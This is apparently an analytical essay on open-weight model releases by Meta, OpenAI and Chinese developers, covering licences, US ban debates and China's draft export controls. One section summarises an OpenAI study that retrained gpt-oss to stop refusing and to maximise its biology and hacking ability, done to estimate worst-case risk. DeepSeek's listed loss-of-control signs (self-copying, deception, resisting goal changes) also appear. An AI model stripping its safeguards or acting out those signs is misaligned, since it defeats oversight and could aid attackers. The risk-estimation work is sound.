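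Glimmer is a small model that Meta distilled from a larger Muse model, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). At 4 bits per parameter it takes up 15 gigabytes, so it fits on a good laptop. Muse Spark Open is a much more substantial release. It is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, which lowered its score on a common capability index by about one point, according to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026). By then Meta had already moved on to version 1.3, and it would not say whether it would release those weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Kitson reported that Wang has since said Meta usually keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, but wants to offer good open alternatives.

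### Which premise changed?

The most obvious change is that Meta now sells access to models. It began in July 2026 with Muse Spark 1.1, which it priced below most comparable models, and Zuckerberg called other laboratories' prices "very extreme". If Meta released the weights, other companies could host the models and take some of its customers, and the licence for Muse Spark Open reflects that concern. Lambert notes that the licence's $20 million threshold applies to a company's total monthly revenue.

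But lost sales are too small to explain much. PPC Land put Meta's advertising revenue at $59.36 billion in a single quarter, or about $237 billion a year at that rate. If Meta sold $1 billion of API access a year and lost all of it to hosts, the loss would be

1 ÷ 237 ≈ 0.4%

of its advertising revenue. As *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out, advertising can also subsidise Meta's cheap API. And Meta had closed the first Muse Spark three months before it began selling version 1.1, although it may have been planning to sell access by then.

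Zuckerberg also changed his view of how much a lead is worth. In his 2024 letter he argued that Meta gave away little by releasing a model because its rivals were so close. In his August 2026 letter, *The Future is for Everyone*, he described an equally close race, in which others copy innovations within months, but concluded that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He was writing there about countries rather than companies, but his reason, that people always want the most advanced model, applies to both.

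Meta's competitive position had changed since 2024, when it was trying to catch up with OpenAI. A company that is behind gains if free models make any lead worth less. By October 2026, Lambert ranked Muse Wonder level with the best models from OpenAI and Google and behind only Anthropic's. Meta had also spent far more. Zuckerberg recalled on Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*, that Meta had decided to commit $100 billion or $200 billion before it had seen the models. By his own argument about shared savings, spending that much is a reason for more openness, since saving 10% would be worth at least $10 billion. But Meta no longer needed to release its best weights to get those savings, because outsiders were already improving the tools for running open models.

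Wang gave danger as the reason for withholding Muse Spark's weights. Zuckerberg had told Patel in 2024 that Meta would not release a model if its abilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible, and Wang's account suggests that Muse Spark met that condition. But that is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's August 2026 letter, in which he played down biological risk, noting that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so. He preferred to control the physical materials and to change course if harmful examples appeared.

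Meta says that Muse Spark Open had additional safety training and met the thresholds in Meta's rules for release, but not that it removed whatever had worried Wang. Fine-tuning might undo that training, but by October people could already download Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which Lambert considers stronger. By the test in the 2024 letter, which compares a model with what is already available, releasing Muse Spark Open would add less danger than releasing Muse Spark would have in April. Meta has not given this as its reason for the release.

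Meta published the weights of Muse Spark only when it had a better model to sell, three days after launching Muse Wonder. That timing is better explained by a wish to protect its lead than by concern about danger alone. A company worried only about danger would have had no particular reason to wait for its next model, though the extra safety training must have taken some of the time.

Kitson suggests that European law was a further motive, because the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements. This probably mattered little for Muse Spark Open. The exemption covers only truly open-source models that don't pose a systemic risk, and Meta's licence restricts commercial use and what people may use the model for.

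### Access without weights

Zuckerberg based his August 2026 letter on the idea of a balance of power. He argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity and business, and concluded that the greatest danger was a lab that trained a powerful model and kept it for itself.

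All of these examples are about who can *use* a model. Meta could meet the requirement with a free assistant that runs on its own servers, which is what most of the letter describes. A closed model can still be available to the public, so Meta can sell access to Muse Wonder without contradicting the argument. But its users then depend on Meta, much as Meta depended on Apple in the way Zuckerberg complained about in 2024.

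Zuckerberg offered two partial answers. Meta would resume "releasing some open source models". Its independent board would also approve the safety criteria for releases and check each release against them, because he did not think anyone should decide such things alone. The board is a limited check, since Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes that elect it. A critic whom Chan and Ortutay (2026) quoted supported shared access to open systems, but objected that only Meta would gain if everyone used systems designed by Meta, even fully open ones. Several competing open models would address his objection better than one very good one.

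Zuckerberg also wanted the United States and its allies to lead in open models, which he expected to account for a large share of the world's AI use. Fortune (2026) reported that he presented Meta's return to openness as a way to challenge DeepSeek and Moonshot. This goal does not require Meta to release its best weights. According to Lambert, Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of the same size and ability. He estimates that Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the American start-up Reflection AI, cut the gap between the best American and Chinese open models roughly in half. Without those two models, more than twenty Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one.

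### A chip seller's reasons

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, is less concerned about where open models come from. When officials in Washington worried about Kimi K3, he told Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used", according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. He had given investors a fuller argument in May 2025. He said that developers all over the world were building on DeepSeek and Qwen, and that the United States would win if those models ran best on American hardware. Their users would then keep buying American chips and improving the software for them. If Washington pushed Chinese developers away, they would tune their models for other chips, such as Huawei's, and the rest of the world might follow.

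Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models. Chips and models are complements, so when one gets cheaper, people want more of the other. A free model leaves a customer with more money for the machines to run it. Open models also bring Nvidia many smaller customers, while some of the largest closed laboratories have alternatives to its chips. Google runs Gemini on chips it designs itself, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's.

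Huang's argument could be right even though he can profit from it, but he applies it only to models, which are not where Nvidia earns most of its money. Nvidia is fairly open with its Nemotron models but keeps private its chip designs and much of CUDA, the software that ties developers to those chips. His argument also does little to support releasing American weights in particular, because Chinese models create just as much demand for Nvidia's chips, as long as export rules let their users buy them.

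Reflection AI, whose investors include Nvidia, bases its business on the preference for American models. Misha Laskin, its chief executive, told TechCrunch in October 2025 that DeepSeek and Qwen were a wake-up call, and that if American companies did nothing, someone else would build the world's standard for AI. He expected large companies and governments to want models they could control, but to hesitate to use Chinese ones for legal reasons. Reflection planned to sell to those customers and publish its models' weights, but not its training data or full training methods. Unlike Meta, it had no stronger closed product to protect, so it had more reason to release its best model.

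### Washington considers a ban

The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 supported open models for reasons similar to Zuckerberg's. Start-ups could use them without depending on a closed provider, businesses and government bodies could keep sensitive data on their own machines, and academics needed weights and training data for rigorous experiments. The plan also said open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become world standards, and it called for leading American ones "founded on American values". It left each developer to decide whether to release its models openly. The government would help researchers and start-ups get computing power and encourage small businesses to adopt open models.

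The plan was written in the hope that the best open models would be American. When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 a year later, officials had to decide whether they still favoured open models if the best ones were Chinese. *Washington confronts China's open-source models* (Albergotti, 2026) reported on 15 July that people in Washington had already been talking about government action for weeks. It also reported that the American laboratories regarded the Chinese models as essentially stolen goods, because they said Chinese companies had built them by distilling American ones. On 22 July Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, threatened sanctions over "covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks" in a post quoted in *US and China to clash over Chinese open models* (Trivium China, 2026).

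According to Lawfare, officials were considering adding Moonshot to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. They were also considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Forlini (2026) said a possible ban would aim to prevent a crippling cyberattack and preserve America's lead. On 30 July Senator Tom Cotton went further and demanded that companies doing business with the government stop using Chinese open models.

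Restricting access to Chinese open models would have hurt start-ups most. In late July the Little Tech Association, a group of nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies, asked the White House not to do so. The founder of one start-up, Particle, said a restriction would bankrupt "hundreds of U.S. companies" at once. Science and Technology Daily said this was no exaggeration, citing figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. From February to July, Chinese open models accounted for more than 30% of American companies' weekly use of the service, peaking at 46%. They were 60% to 80% cheaper than leading American models. But companies that use OpenRouter can often switch models easily, so many would face higher bills rather than bankruptcy.

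Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations published their own letter on 27 July. They argued that early restrictions would push innovation abroad and that "competition is what keeps the gains of AI broadly shared". Because the letter does not mention China, companies could sign it without defending Moonshot. Many signatories stood to gain from open models. Nvidia sells the chips used to run them, and Microsoft rents out servers and offers open models, including Muse Spark Open, through its cloud.

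Two weeks later, Zuckerberg wrote that restricting foreign open models would leave Americans with worse AI and concentrate power, and that it would be better to make American ones easier to build. He wanted fewer restrictions on training data and defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". This position conflicts with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and to some extent with Meta's own licence for Muse Spark Open. Lambert points out that the licence's conditions also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether another developer can safely train on them.

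A ban would also have addressed either of the government's worries poorly. Amodei had already pointed out that it would do little to stop attackers. Sanctions might deter future distillation but could not take back what Moonshot had already learned. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposed testing every model, Chinese or American, for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and making market access depend on the result. That addresses the danger more directly, though like Amodei's similar proposal, it would be harder on open models than on closed ones.

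In September, Mozilla wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". The government could still restrict what its own staff used, and on 21 October TechCentral.ie reported that federal agencies could no longer use DeepSeek.

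## OpenAI's change of course, from Altman's admission to gpt-oss

OpenAI moved toward releasing weights in 2025, while Meta grew more cautious about it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in January that the company had been on the wrong side of history. OpenAI published the two gpt-oss models on 5 August, six days after Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. They were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Both were strong for their size, but neither matched the best model OpenAI was selling.

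### The exchange on Reddit

On 31 January 2025, six of OpenAI's leaders took questions on Reddit. A user called lolzinventor asked, "Would you consider releasing some model weights, and publishing some research?" Altman replied that they were discussing it and wrote, "i personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here". He said OpenAI needed to work out a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone at the company agreed with him and it was "not our current highest priority". Sherrer (2025), in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”*, also quotes Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, who said the company was considering more releases but had made no final decisions.

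DeepSeek had released R1 eleven days earlier, and its app had just overtaken ChatGPT at the top of the American download chart. Another user asked Altman whether DeepSeek had changed his plans. He called R1 a very good model and said OpenAI would make better ones but would have "less of a lead than we did in previous years", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). He also promised to show users more of the reasoning behind ChatGPT's answers, and credited R1 for that decision. He didn't say R1 had changed his mind about weights, but the timing makes it likely that it played a part.

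Altman conceded less than his phrase suggests. The user had asked about *some* weights and *some* research, so OpenAI could do everything he said it was discussing and still keep its best models closed. He did not withdraw the company's argument that dangerous models belong on its own servers, or say what the mistake had been. He may have meant that open models were going to spread anyway and that OpenAI was missing out, in which case releasing one popular open model would correct the mistake. If he meant that OpenAI had been wrong to keep so much from the public, it would have to release much more.

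Altman had considered releasing weights before, for a less generous reason. In October 2022 he emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to publish a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, or someone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026) quotes the email, which came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. The plan could work only for the first company to release a model of that quality, and by 2025 DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba had all released models far better than GPT-3. The email doesn't prove what Altman wanted in 2025, but it shows that he could favour releasing a model without thinking that closed models were wrong.

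### "They can't be pulled back"

Altman announced the new model in March 2025, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. The same month, OpenAI told the White House that choosing between open and closed models was "a false choice" and that the two could be used together to get people building on "American rails".

Altman postponed the release of the open-weight model twice. In June he said that the researchers had come up with "something unexpected and quite amazing", as Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* reported. In July, a week before the new date, he said that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote in a post quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*, adding that this was new for the company. His colleague Aidan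 Clark said the model "can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), meaning that OpenAI could not retire it in favour of a newer one, as it regularly does with the models it hosts.

OpenAI had published model weights before, releasing GPT-2's in stages in 2019. In 2025 it released both sizes of gpt-oss on the same day, about three weeks later than planned, and relied on finding out beforehand the worst that people could do with them.

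### What OpenAI published and what it kept

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) gives the following figures. Both models have a mixture-of-experts design .

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 117 billion | 21 billion |
| Parameters used for each token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Experts (groups of parameters) in each layer | 128, of which 4 are active | 32, of which 4 are active |
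| Memory needed | 80 gigabytes | 16 gigabytes |
| Closed OpenAI model with similar results | o4-mini | o3-mini |

OpenAI published the weights already rounded to about 4 bits each, so the larger model takes up roughly 60 gigabytes and runs on a single data-centre chip, while the smaller one runs on a good laptop. Both are under the Apache 2.0 licence, and OpenAI arranged for more than a dozen services to offer them from the first day. It did not offer them through its own API, though it said it might consider doing so later. DeepSeek, by contrast, makes much of its money by serving models that others can also host.

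OpenAI did not release the training data or training code for gpt-oss, as Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here* pointed out. OpenAI described the data only as mostly English text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. Users of gpt-oss can read all of the models' reasoning, whereas OpenAI's hosted models showed only a summary. OpenAI had also avoided training the gpt-oss models to make their reasoning look acceptable, so that researchers could search it for signs of deception or misuse.

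The larger model came close to o4-mini, a small hosted model, on OpenAI's main reasoning tests, and beat it on health questions and competition mathematics. OpenAI also wrote that the model matched or beat o4-mini at competitive programming. But BusinessGhana's *OpenAI launches two open AI reasoning models* reports that it scored 2622 on Codeforces, a programming contest site, which was higher than R1 but lower than o4-mini and o3, OpenAI's larger reasoning model.

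Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, which Altman called "a significant step along our path to AGI", and kept its weights private. AIwire's *GPT-5 Arrives As OpenAI Explores $500B Valuation and Ships Open Models* (2025) reported that the company was also discussing a share sale that week at a $500 billion valuation. Launching the models so close together limited what OpenAI stood to lose, since customers who might have switched from o4-mini to a free equivalent now had a better hosted model to pay for. OpenAI told developers that its API was still the best option for models that could handle images or came with built-in tools.

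### Democratic rails

Altman's two main reasons for the release, quoted by Fortune (2025) and BusinessGhana, were to "get AI into the hands of the most people possible" and to have the world build on "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values". OpenAI added that open models would help poorer countries and small organisations that could not afford closed ones, as well as governments that must keep data inside their borders and cannot use an outside cloud service.

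The last of these is the best reason to release weights in particular, because a hosted model is no use to such a government. Wide access is a weaker reason, as it was for Zuckerberg, since ChatGPT already had a free version that worked on any phone.

Chinese founders talk about access in much the same way. MiniMax's Mars Xue, for example, speaks of sharing intelligence with everyone. OpenAI's "rails" also resemble Alibaba chief Eddie Wu's hope that Qwen will become the Android of AI. Both companies want others to build on their free models, and Alibaba can sell those people cloud services while OpenAI can sell them stronger models.

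OpenAI's political language refers to democracy as well as a country, while Yang Zhilin and Liang Wenfeng refer only to China. Yang writes of Chinese insights and strength, and Liang said that China should contribute to technology instead of taking a free ride. OpenAI did not explain how model weights could be based on democratic values. It may have meant the models' behaviour, since it trained them to follow its published rules for how its models should act. But users can train that behaviour away, as the American search company Perplexity had done with R1 in February 2025, when it released a version without DeepSeek's political censorship. An authoritarian government could retrain gpt-oss just as easily, and the Apache 2.0 licence would allow it.

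OpenAI may instead have meant that it is better for the world to depend on American companies than on Chinese ones. That argument is clearer, but it supports open weights less well than hosted models, because people who have downloaded a model no longer depend on its maker. They might still get used to the maker's tools and wait for its next version. BusinessGhana suggested a more immediate motive: pleasing developers and the Trump administration, which had called for leading American open models in its *AI Action Plan* only weeks before.

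OpenAI did not use Liang's argument that openness attracts talented people and keeps a team together, although Ilya Sutskever had argued in 2016 that openness attracts talented people. Unlike Liang, OpenAI discussed danger at length.

### Training a model to do its worst

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how much harm attackers could do by retraining gpt-oss. They noted that developers of earlier open models such as Gemma and Llama 3 had reported how often the released models refused dangerous requests. The OpenAI team instead followed the company's advice to the NTIA and retrained gpt-oss-120b the way an attacker might.

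The team imagined a group with skilled engineers and a computing budget of more than a million dollars that could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one further. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The team then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions, including some about mistakes in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

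They compared the results with those of o3 and three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the lower of the two danger levels in its Preparedness Framework. A model is High in biology if it would meaningfully help beginners create a known biological threat. The retrained gpt-oss's results on the team's own biology tests are below.

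| What the test measures | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Working out why an experiment failed, using unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

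SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with the team. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than R1-0528 with web search. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for these tests.

Training made little difference in cybersecurity. The model stayed below o3 on every test, and no model made progress in five simulated computer networks without hints. Most of its failures had little to do with hacking, and came from misjudging how long commands would take and giving up on promising approaches too early. An attacker could run it repeatedly, but the team estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional-level ones. An attacker working on a private copy of some software might be able to make that many attempts, but one attacking a live system would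 probably be noticed.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add at most a little to what people could do in biology, and that the added danger was small. Three outside groups of experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations. The comparison probably also overstated the already small difference between gpt-oss and the three Chinese models, because the team retrained only its own model and the others could probably have scored higher with the same treatment.

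### A standard that moves with the competition

OpenAI could say that gpt-oss added little because Chinese companies had already released models nearly as good. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had kept their weights private, releasing the same model would have added much more. OpenAI's decision therefore depended partly on its competitors' decisions, which it did not control and whose safety it had not assessed.

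If every developer reasons this way, the danger can grow without anybody taking a large step. Suppose each new open model scores four points above the best existing one, everyone regards four points as small, and models become seriously dangerous fifteen points above today's best. The fourth release is then

4 × 4 = 16 points

above today's best and has crossed the line. Wallace and colleagues warned of exactly this and said that developers should consider a model's total danger as well as what it adds.

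OpenAI did apply such a limit, since it also required gpt-oss to be below High. But it may become hard to build a model that people want and that meets both requirements. To win users from Qwen and DeepSeek, an American open model has to be at least as good as their models of the same size. Once the best of those models reach High, OpenAI cannot match them and stay below High. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace, and that developers would then need new methods, such as ways to stop users from retraining a model for certain tasks.

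The study also shows only what OpenAI's researchers could achieve in the summer of 2025 with fairly simple tools and small sets of training problems. None of the cybersecurity challenges involved unknown flaws in real software. Attackers can now combine the same weights with better tools, but this limitation matters less because an attacker in late 2026 can download a much more capable model than gpt-oss.

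### What OpenAI has done since

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, versions of the same two models fine-tuned to sort text according to rules the user writes. A website might use them to find posts that break its policies. OpenAI does not appear to have published a stronger general-purpose open-weight model since August 2025. In February 2026 Altman said in India that he worried about the United States falling behind in open source and that "we should do more", according to Frontier Voices, a site that summarises the views of AI leaders.

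His colleagues have sounded less keen. When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape", as Krywko reported. He also called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow progress. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes Ball as personally supportive of open models and treats his remark as an economic argument that free models threaten the income that pays for the next generation of closed ones. That concern applies to a free model nearly as good as OpenAI's best, but hardly to gpt-oss.

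On 23 July Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", but he avoided saying outright that he opposed a ban on Chinese ones. OpenAI was not among the first to sign that month's letter in favour of open weights. The State of AI observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell access to closed models and would benefit if Washington restricted foreign open ones. Altman said he was glad to see support for open weights, and OpenAI then signed the letter. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggests that OpenAI worried about the government deciding which models companies may offer. OpenAI had worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, weeks after Fable's shutdown.

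According to Latent Space's *Much ado about Open Weights* (2026), the New York Times reported the same week that OpenAI and Anthropic had been quietly lobbying for restrictions on open models, especially those from Moonshot and Z.ai. If the report is right, OpenAI was asking for restrictions while signing a letter against them. OpenAI might reply that it wanted action only against companies that had copied its models through distillation.

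There is little sign so far that the world is building on OpenAI's open models. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights and that seven of those were Chinese. The figures exclude people who run models on their own machines, for whom gpt-oss was largely designed, so they probably understate how much gpt-oss is used.

### An exception below the frontier

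In 2025 OpenAI gave up its policy of withholding the weights of every new language model, however harmless, which it had followed for more than five years. The model it released nearly equalled a product it was selling, and OpenAI tested it more severely than most developers of open models had tested theirs.

But OpenAI has not applied its new reasoning to its own products. In the study, Wallace and colleagues also removed o4-mini's refusals and found that it was about as capable in biology as gpt-oss. If gpt-oss was safe to release, o4-mini probably was too, at least for text. OpenAI still kept o4-mini's weights private and trained separate models to give away. Danger does not explain that choice very well. OpenAI may have wanted to protect the design of its products or to keep charging for them.

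The gap between OpenAI's strongest models and those it would release has meanwhile grown much wider. Its study put gpt-oss below High in August 2025, and thirteen months later OpenAI placed Astra at Critical. Altman's admission led to an exception for models below the frontier, which OpenAI has used sparingly. Publishing the weights of its older flagships once open models had overtaken them would be better evidence of a change of principle, and by OpenAI's own reasoning would add little danger. It has not done so with GPT-4 or o3.

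## How risk and state control entered the Chinese position

OpenAI tested how much harm people could do with gpt-oss before it published the weights in 2025. Chinese developers were releasing models of similar ability with much less public discussion of danger, and Liang Wenfeng did not raise the subject with his investors in May 2026. This changed later in 2026, when the Chinese government drafted export controls on some AI technologies in October and DeepSeek set out in December when it would keep a model's weights private.

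### Xi Jinping on openness and control

On 17 July 2026, the day Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called on his audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". In the same speech he asked for more awareness of risk and for AI that is secure and controllable, and he closed by calling for better measures "to guard against loss of control". Some observers still concluded that China had committed itself to open weights whatever the risks.

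*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. Xi has paired development with security since 2014, and a Chinese regulation on generative AI commits the state to giving them equal emphasis. The phrase "open source and openness" comes from a 2017 national AI plan, where it meant sharing technology in general, so it was not a new promise about model weights. "Security" can also mean safety, since Mandarin generally uses the same word for both.

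Chinese officials could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Webster infers from their inaction that they did not consider the risk unacceptable, though they may not have looked very closely. Their inaction is weak evidence of what they would do with a much more capable model.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change officials' minds. People in China have to pass several identity checks to get online and reach a large audience, Chinese models have some political discipline trained into their weights, and the hardware to run the best ones at full capacity can cost millions of dollars. He finds it more plausible that officials would act if open models made cyberattacks on Chinese interests much easier.

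Nine days before the speech, Mark Witzke, who researches US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, had given Shen (2026) of the South China Morning Post a similar prediction. He said that as open models approached the abilities of Claude Mythos, China "may make the same calculation as the US" and judge them too dangerous to release, especially in open form. However, Anthropic itself had made that calculation for Mythos when it limited access to the model. No leading Chinese developer had publicly done anything similar by July, so it looked as if the state would have to make that decision in China.

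### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October the ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a draft revision of China's export catalogue, which lists technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The official text (商务部 [Ministry of Commerce], 2026) covers 40 technologies, of which 23 are in AI, five in biomedicine and twelve in solar power. The AI technologies concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reported that the ministries proposed to ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict exports of the other 26. Social media accounts differed over what the draft would mean for open models.

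The AI examples the commerce ministry mentioned are about hacking. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson listed AI that generates and mutates malicious code among the technologies to be banned from export, and AI that helps find software flaws among those to be restricted. The spokesperson warned that non-state groups could use the malicious-code technology against infrastructure, defence and government systems. American laboratories give much the same reason for keeping their weights closed.

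The body of the notice sets no threshold for model size or training compute. The ministries put the technical limits in an annex. The spokesperson said most of the listed technologies have specific limits, but the only one quoted in the answers was for factories that make polysilicon for solar panels.

A ban on malicious-code technology is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model than to a program built for hacking. OpenAI's Astra can write ordinary software and also exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. If a Chinese company built a similar model, officials could treat it as a programming assistant or as a banned technology, and the spokesperson's answers do not make clear which they would choose. The choice would matter because a company can get a licence to export a restricted technology but not a banned one.

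The draft controls had no immediate force, but the notice also introduced a temporary registration requirement that did. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must register on the ministry's online system before it exports any of the listed technologies, and this includes exports that it has begun but not finished. The requirement applies when a company

- transfers ownership of a technology to someone abroad,
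- licenses a technology in China for use abroad,
- comes under foreign ownership or control, if it owns such a technology, or
- exports in some other way that the ministry has said it must register.

The exporter has to identify itself, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value of the deal. It decides for itself whether its technology is on the list.

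This procedure suits a sale better than a public release, because a developer that publishes weights has no single recipient to name and no deal to put a value on.

### Downloads, installations and APIs

The ministry plans to apply only light controls to open releases. The spokesperson said companies would automatically get licences to open-source restricted AI technologies, and in most cases could export as soon as they had filed the paperwork. The controls would not cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. This exemption presumably covers only what a company has published, so Moonshot's release of K3's weights would not exempt any training methods it has kept private.

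The rules for other ways of offering a model abroad depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The proposed rules for a model on the restricted list would work as follows.

| What the Chinese company does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Answers foreign users through an API, app or website | Not an export of the model |
| Provides a lightweight version that runs on the user's device | Not an export of the model |
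| Publishes the weights | Export, with an automatic licence |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Installs the model on other servers abroad | Export, with an ordinary licence |

A company could therefore publish weights for the whole world more easily than it could install the same model for one foreign customer. This makes more sense as industrial policy than as a way to prevent misuse, since officials can check a single customer but not everyone who might download a file. A private installation gives valuable technology to one foreign buyer, while a public release adds to the open-source ecosystem that the ministry says it wants to support.

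American laboratories also treat an API as the safer way to offer a model, but because it lets them stop misuse. The Chinese draft exempts API access, whatever the customer does with the answers, because the model stays in China. If a foreign criminal used a Chinese model through an API to break into a hospital's computers, nobody would have broken these export rules.

Even an automatic licence would give the government notice of a release and a way to refuse permission later. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), reads the draft as a sign that Beijing can stop the release of open models, though it is not doing so now. Developers who rely on new Chinese models have reason to take that seriously, because the government could block the next version even though it cannot take back weights they have already downloaded.

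### Two companies register

On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them for use abroad. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports this and calls the registration an "approval", but the official notice requires only registration and does not mention any power to refuse. The two registrations suggest that the companies thought the draft covered some of their technology, or preferred not to take the risk. They do not show that officials tested the models and found them safe.

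Companies kept releasing weights while the draft was open for comment. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) noted that people could download Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro at the start of November. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. The comment period ended on 15 November, but companies must keep registering until a final catalogue takes effect.

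### DeepSeek puts its conditions in writing

DeepSeek had studied the dangers of its models before but had published little about that work. In September 2025 Digitimes passed on a report that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks, with no details of what it covered. Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange in Singapore, said that OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish such assessments, partly to help them raise money. Experts told the outlet that Chinese companies keep theirs private because officials are watching for threats from AI and bad news could damage market confidence.

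On the evening of 3 December 2026 DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from advanced models. The next day the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) noticed that DeepSeek had taken the file down. Its report, *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), relied on copies that readers had saved and gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may be revising the policy, so its terms could change. The summary is still the most detailed public statement by a Chinese developer about when it would not release weights.

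According to National Business Daily, DeepSeek began the summary by acknowledging growing research suggesting that frontier models may already be able to cause systemic harm. It named four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that DeepSeek defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, change or shut down a model. Signs include a model copying or improving itself, deceiving people, seeking power or resisting changes to its goals.

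DeepSeek also restated its commitment to open weights. The reasons it gave, as 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, lists them, are that release

- speeds up academic research and economic innovation,
- lets outsiders examine and verify how a model behaves,
- lets users keep their data under local control, and
- gives defenders tools they can adapt, so that they depend less on any single provider.

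This list leaves out Liang's reasons, which were about keeping his team together and restraining profit. The policy's reasons all concern benefits to other people, and most would fit in Zuckerberg's 2024 letter or the Trump administration's *AI Action Plan*. The difference may only reflect the different audiences, since a public policy on risk has to explain why release is good for society.

The policy's stated purpose is to manage the risk of release while preserving the value of openness, and DeepSeek wrote that it does not regard openness itself as a risk. But DeepSeek accepted the main point of the American argument, that a developer that publishes weights gives up most of its control and its server-side safeguards.

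### What would stop a release

For this reason, DeepSeek would decide separately whether to approve a model for its online service and for public download. Before publishing any weights, it would test the model in all four areas with the service's safeguards switched off.

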